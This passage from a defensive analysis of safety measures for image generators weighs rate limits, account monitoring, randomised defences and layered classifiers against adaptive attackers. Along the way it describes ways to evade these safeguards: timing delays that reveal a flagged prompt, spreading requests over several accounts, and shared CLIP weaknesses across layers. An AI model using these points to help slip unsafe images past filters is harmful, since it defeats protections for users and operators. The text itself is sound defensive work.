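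DiSCO's delays also let a user guess that the first image failed the safety check. In the latest measurements by Zhang and colleagues, DiSCO took 72 to 140 seconds per flagged prompt, depending on the generator and the hardware, while the same systems took at most about six seconds to produce an unflagged image. PromptGuard and PromptSafe don't have this problem because they take almost the same time for every request.

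### Limits on attempts

A service can respond by limiting how often people can try. Under the simple assumptions used earlier, such a limit is a useful addition to a strong defence but does little for a weak one. If each attempt has a 24% chance of success, as with POSI, a user with only ten attempts still has a 93.6% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance is 0.87%, cutting the number of attempts from 100 to ten lowers the overall chance of success from 58% to about 8%.

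Another reason DiSCO needs a limit is that its search on Flux takes about 190 times as much computation as generating one image, and each new flagged prompt starts a search. A few users who keep sending unsafe requests could occupy a large share of the service's processors.

The tests of POSI, PromptGuard, PromptSafe and DiSCO count images or prompts rather than accounts, so they provide no direct evidence about rate limits. A limit also restricts honest users. Designers often make dozens of versions of a picture, so a cap of ten images would be too low for their work. Counting only flagged requests towards the limit would be less disruptive if the classifier seldom flags harmless ones.

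### Monitoring accounts

Operators can correct many of a classifier's mistakes on single prompts by looking at an account's history. As a rough example, PromptSafe's gate at its normal accuracy would flag about 20 of 20 malicious prompts and one or two of 20 harmless ones. Under attack, it would flag about 14 of the malicious prompts and four of the harmless ones. An operator who reviewed accounts with ten or more flagged prompts in 20 would usually still tell the two kinds of user apart, even though the gate under attack misses nearly a third of malicious prompts.

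This is a calculation, not a test, and it assumes that errors are spread randomly across users. In practice, they probably affect the same people repeatedly. Someone who illustrates horror novels or teaches anatomy could trigger the classifier every day and look like an attacker. A person should review such accounts before the service suspends them.

Monitoring also covers only the requests that reach the service, so it can't detect preparation done elsewhere. It becomes less reliable if one person spreads requests over several accounts. It does make a long search on the service riskier for the attacker, and such a search is the main difference between an attacker who probes the service and one who uses a list of prompts copied from others.

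### Randomising the defence

An operator could prepare several defences, such as different rewriting instructions, and choose one at random for each request. An attacker who doesn't know which one is active has to find a prompt that works against the mixture. In symbols,

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[q(p,D)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\max_{p}\ q(p,D)\big],$$

where $q(p,D)$ is the probability that prompt $p$ produces an unsafe image under defence $D$. The left side is the attacker's best result without knowing the choice, and the right side is the best result with that knowledge.

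Suppose one prompt succeeds 80% of the time against the first of two defences and 10% against the second, and another prompt has the reverse success rates. If these are the best prompts available and the operator always uses the same defence, a probing attacker can reach 80%. If the operator instead picks a defence at random each time, with equal odds, either prompt succeeds only 45% of the time. Random selection also makes it harder for the attacker to learn from the responses, because the same prompt can give different results.

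But an attacker who makes ten attempts, each with a 45% chance of success, still succeeds at least once 99.7% of the time. Randomising therefore helps mainly when the operator also limits attempts. The defences in the mixture also have to be good. PromptGuard's vectors varied widely in quality with the training setting, so an operator who rotated through all of them would often be using a poor one.

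Many of these systems contain some randomness, since the generator starts from new noise and DiSCO draws new reference images at each step. Their designers added it for other reasons, and the tests don't measure whether it slows attackers.

### Adding more layers

The best evidence is for combining defences. In tests by Wu and colleagues, POSI reduced the number of flagged images to 49% of the original, and a negative prompt reduced it to 55%. If the two failed independently, using both would lower the probability of an inappropriate image from 0.49 to about 0.13, which matches the measured result. The same calculation predicts 0.12 for POSI with Erased Stable Diffusion, but the measured result was 0.24. Operators have to test each combination because some defences fail on the same prompts or interfere with each other.

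Combining DiSCO with another defence also helped against the APT attack. NudeNet flagged 12.9% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DiSCO alone, and between 0.4% and 1.3% when Zhang and colleagues combined it with each of four other defences. As in DiSCO's other tests, redrawing may account for some of the improvement. With Safe Latent Diffusion, the combination had the drawback of a lower CLIP score, which fell from 0.23 before the attack to 0.19 with the attack and DiSCO.

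In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, a complete product, blocking brought a much larger improvement in instant mode than POSI achieved by rewriting prompts, but blocking works by withholding some images.

These results are all averages, but an attacker who adapts will look for the prompts that get through every layer. Those prompts are easier to find if the layers share a weakness. PromptSafe's gate, Q16 and the Multi-Headed classifier all build on CLIP, which also supplies the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a service that combined them would have several checks that miss some of the same attacks. A final image check that uses a different kind of model and can withhold the picture would add more protection than another CLIP-based classifier.
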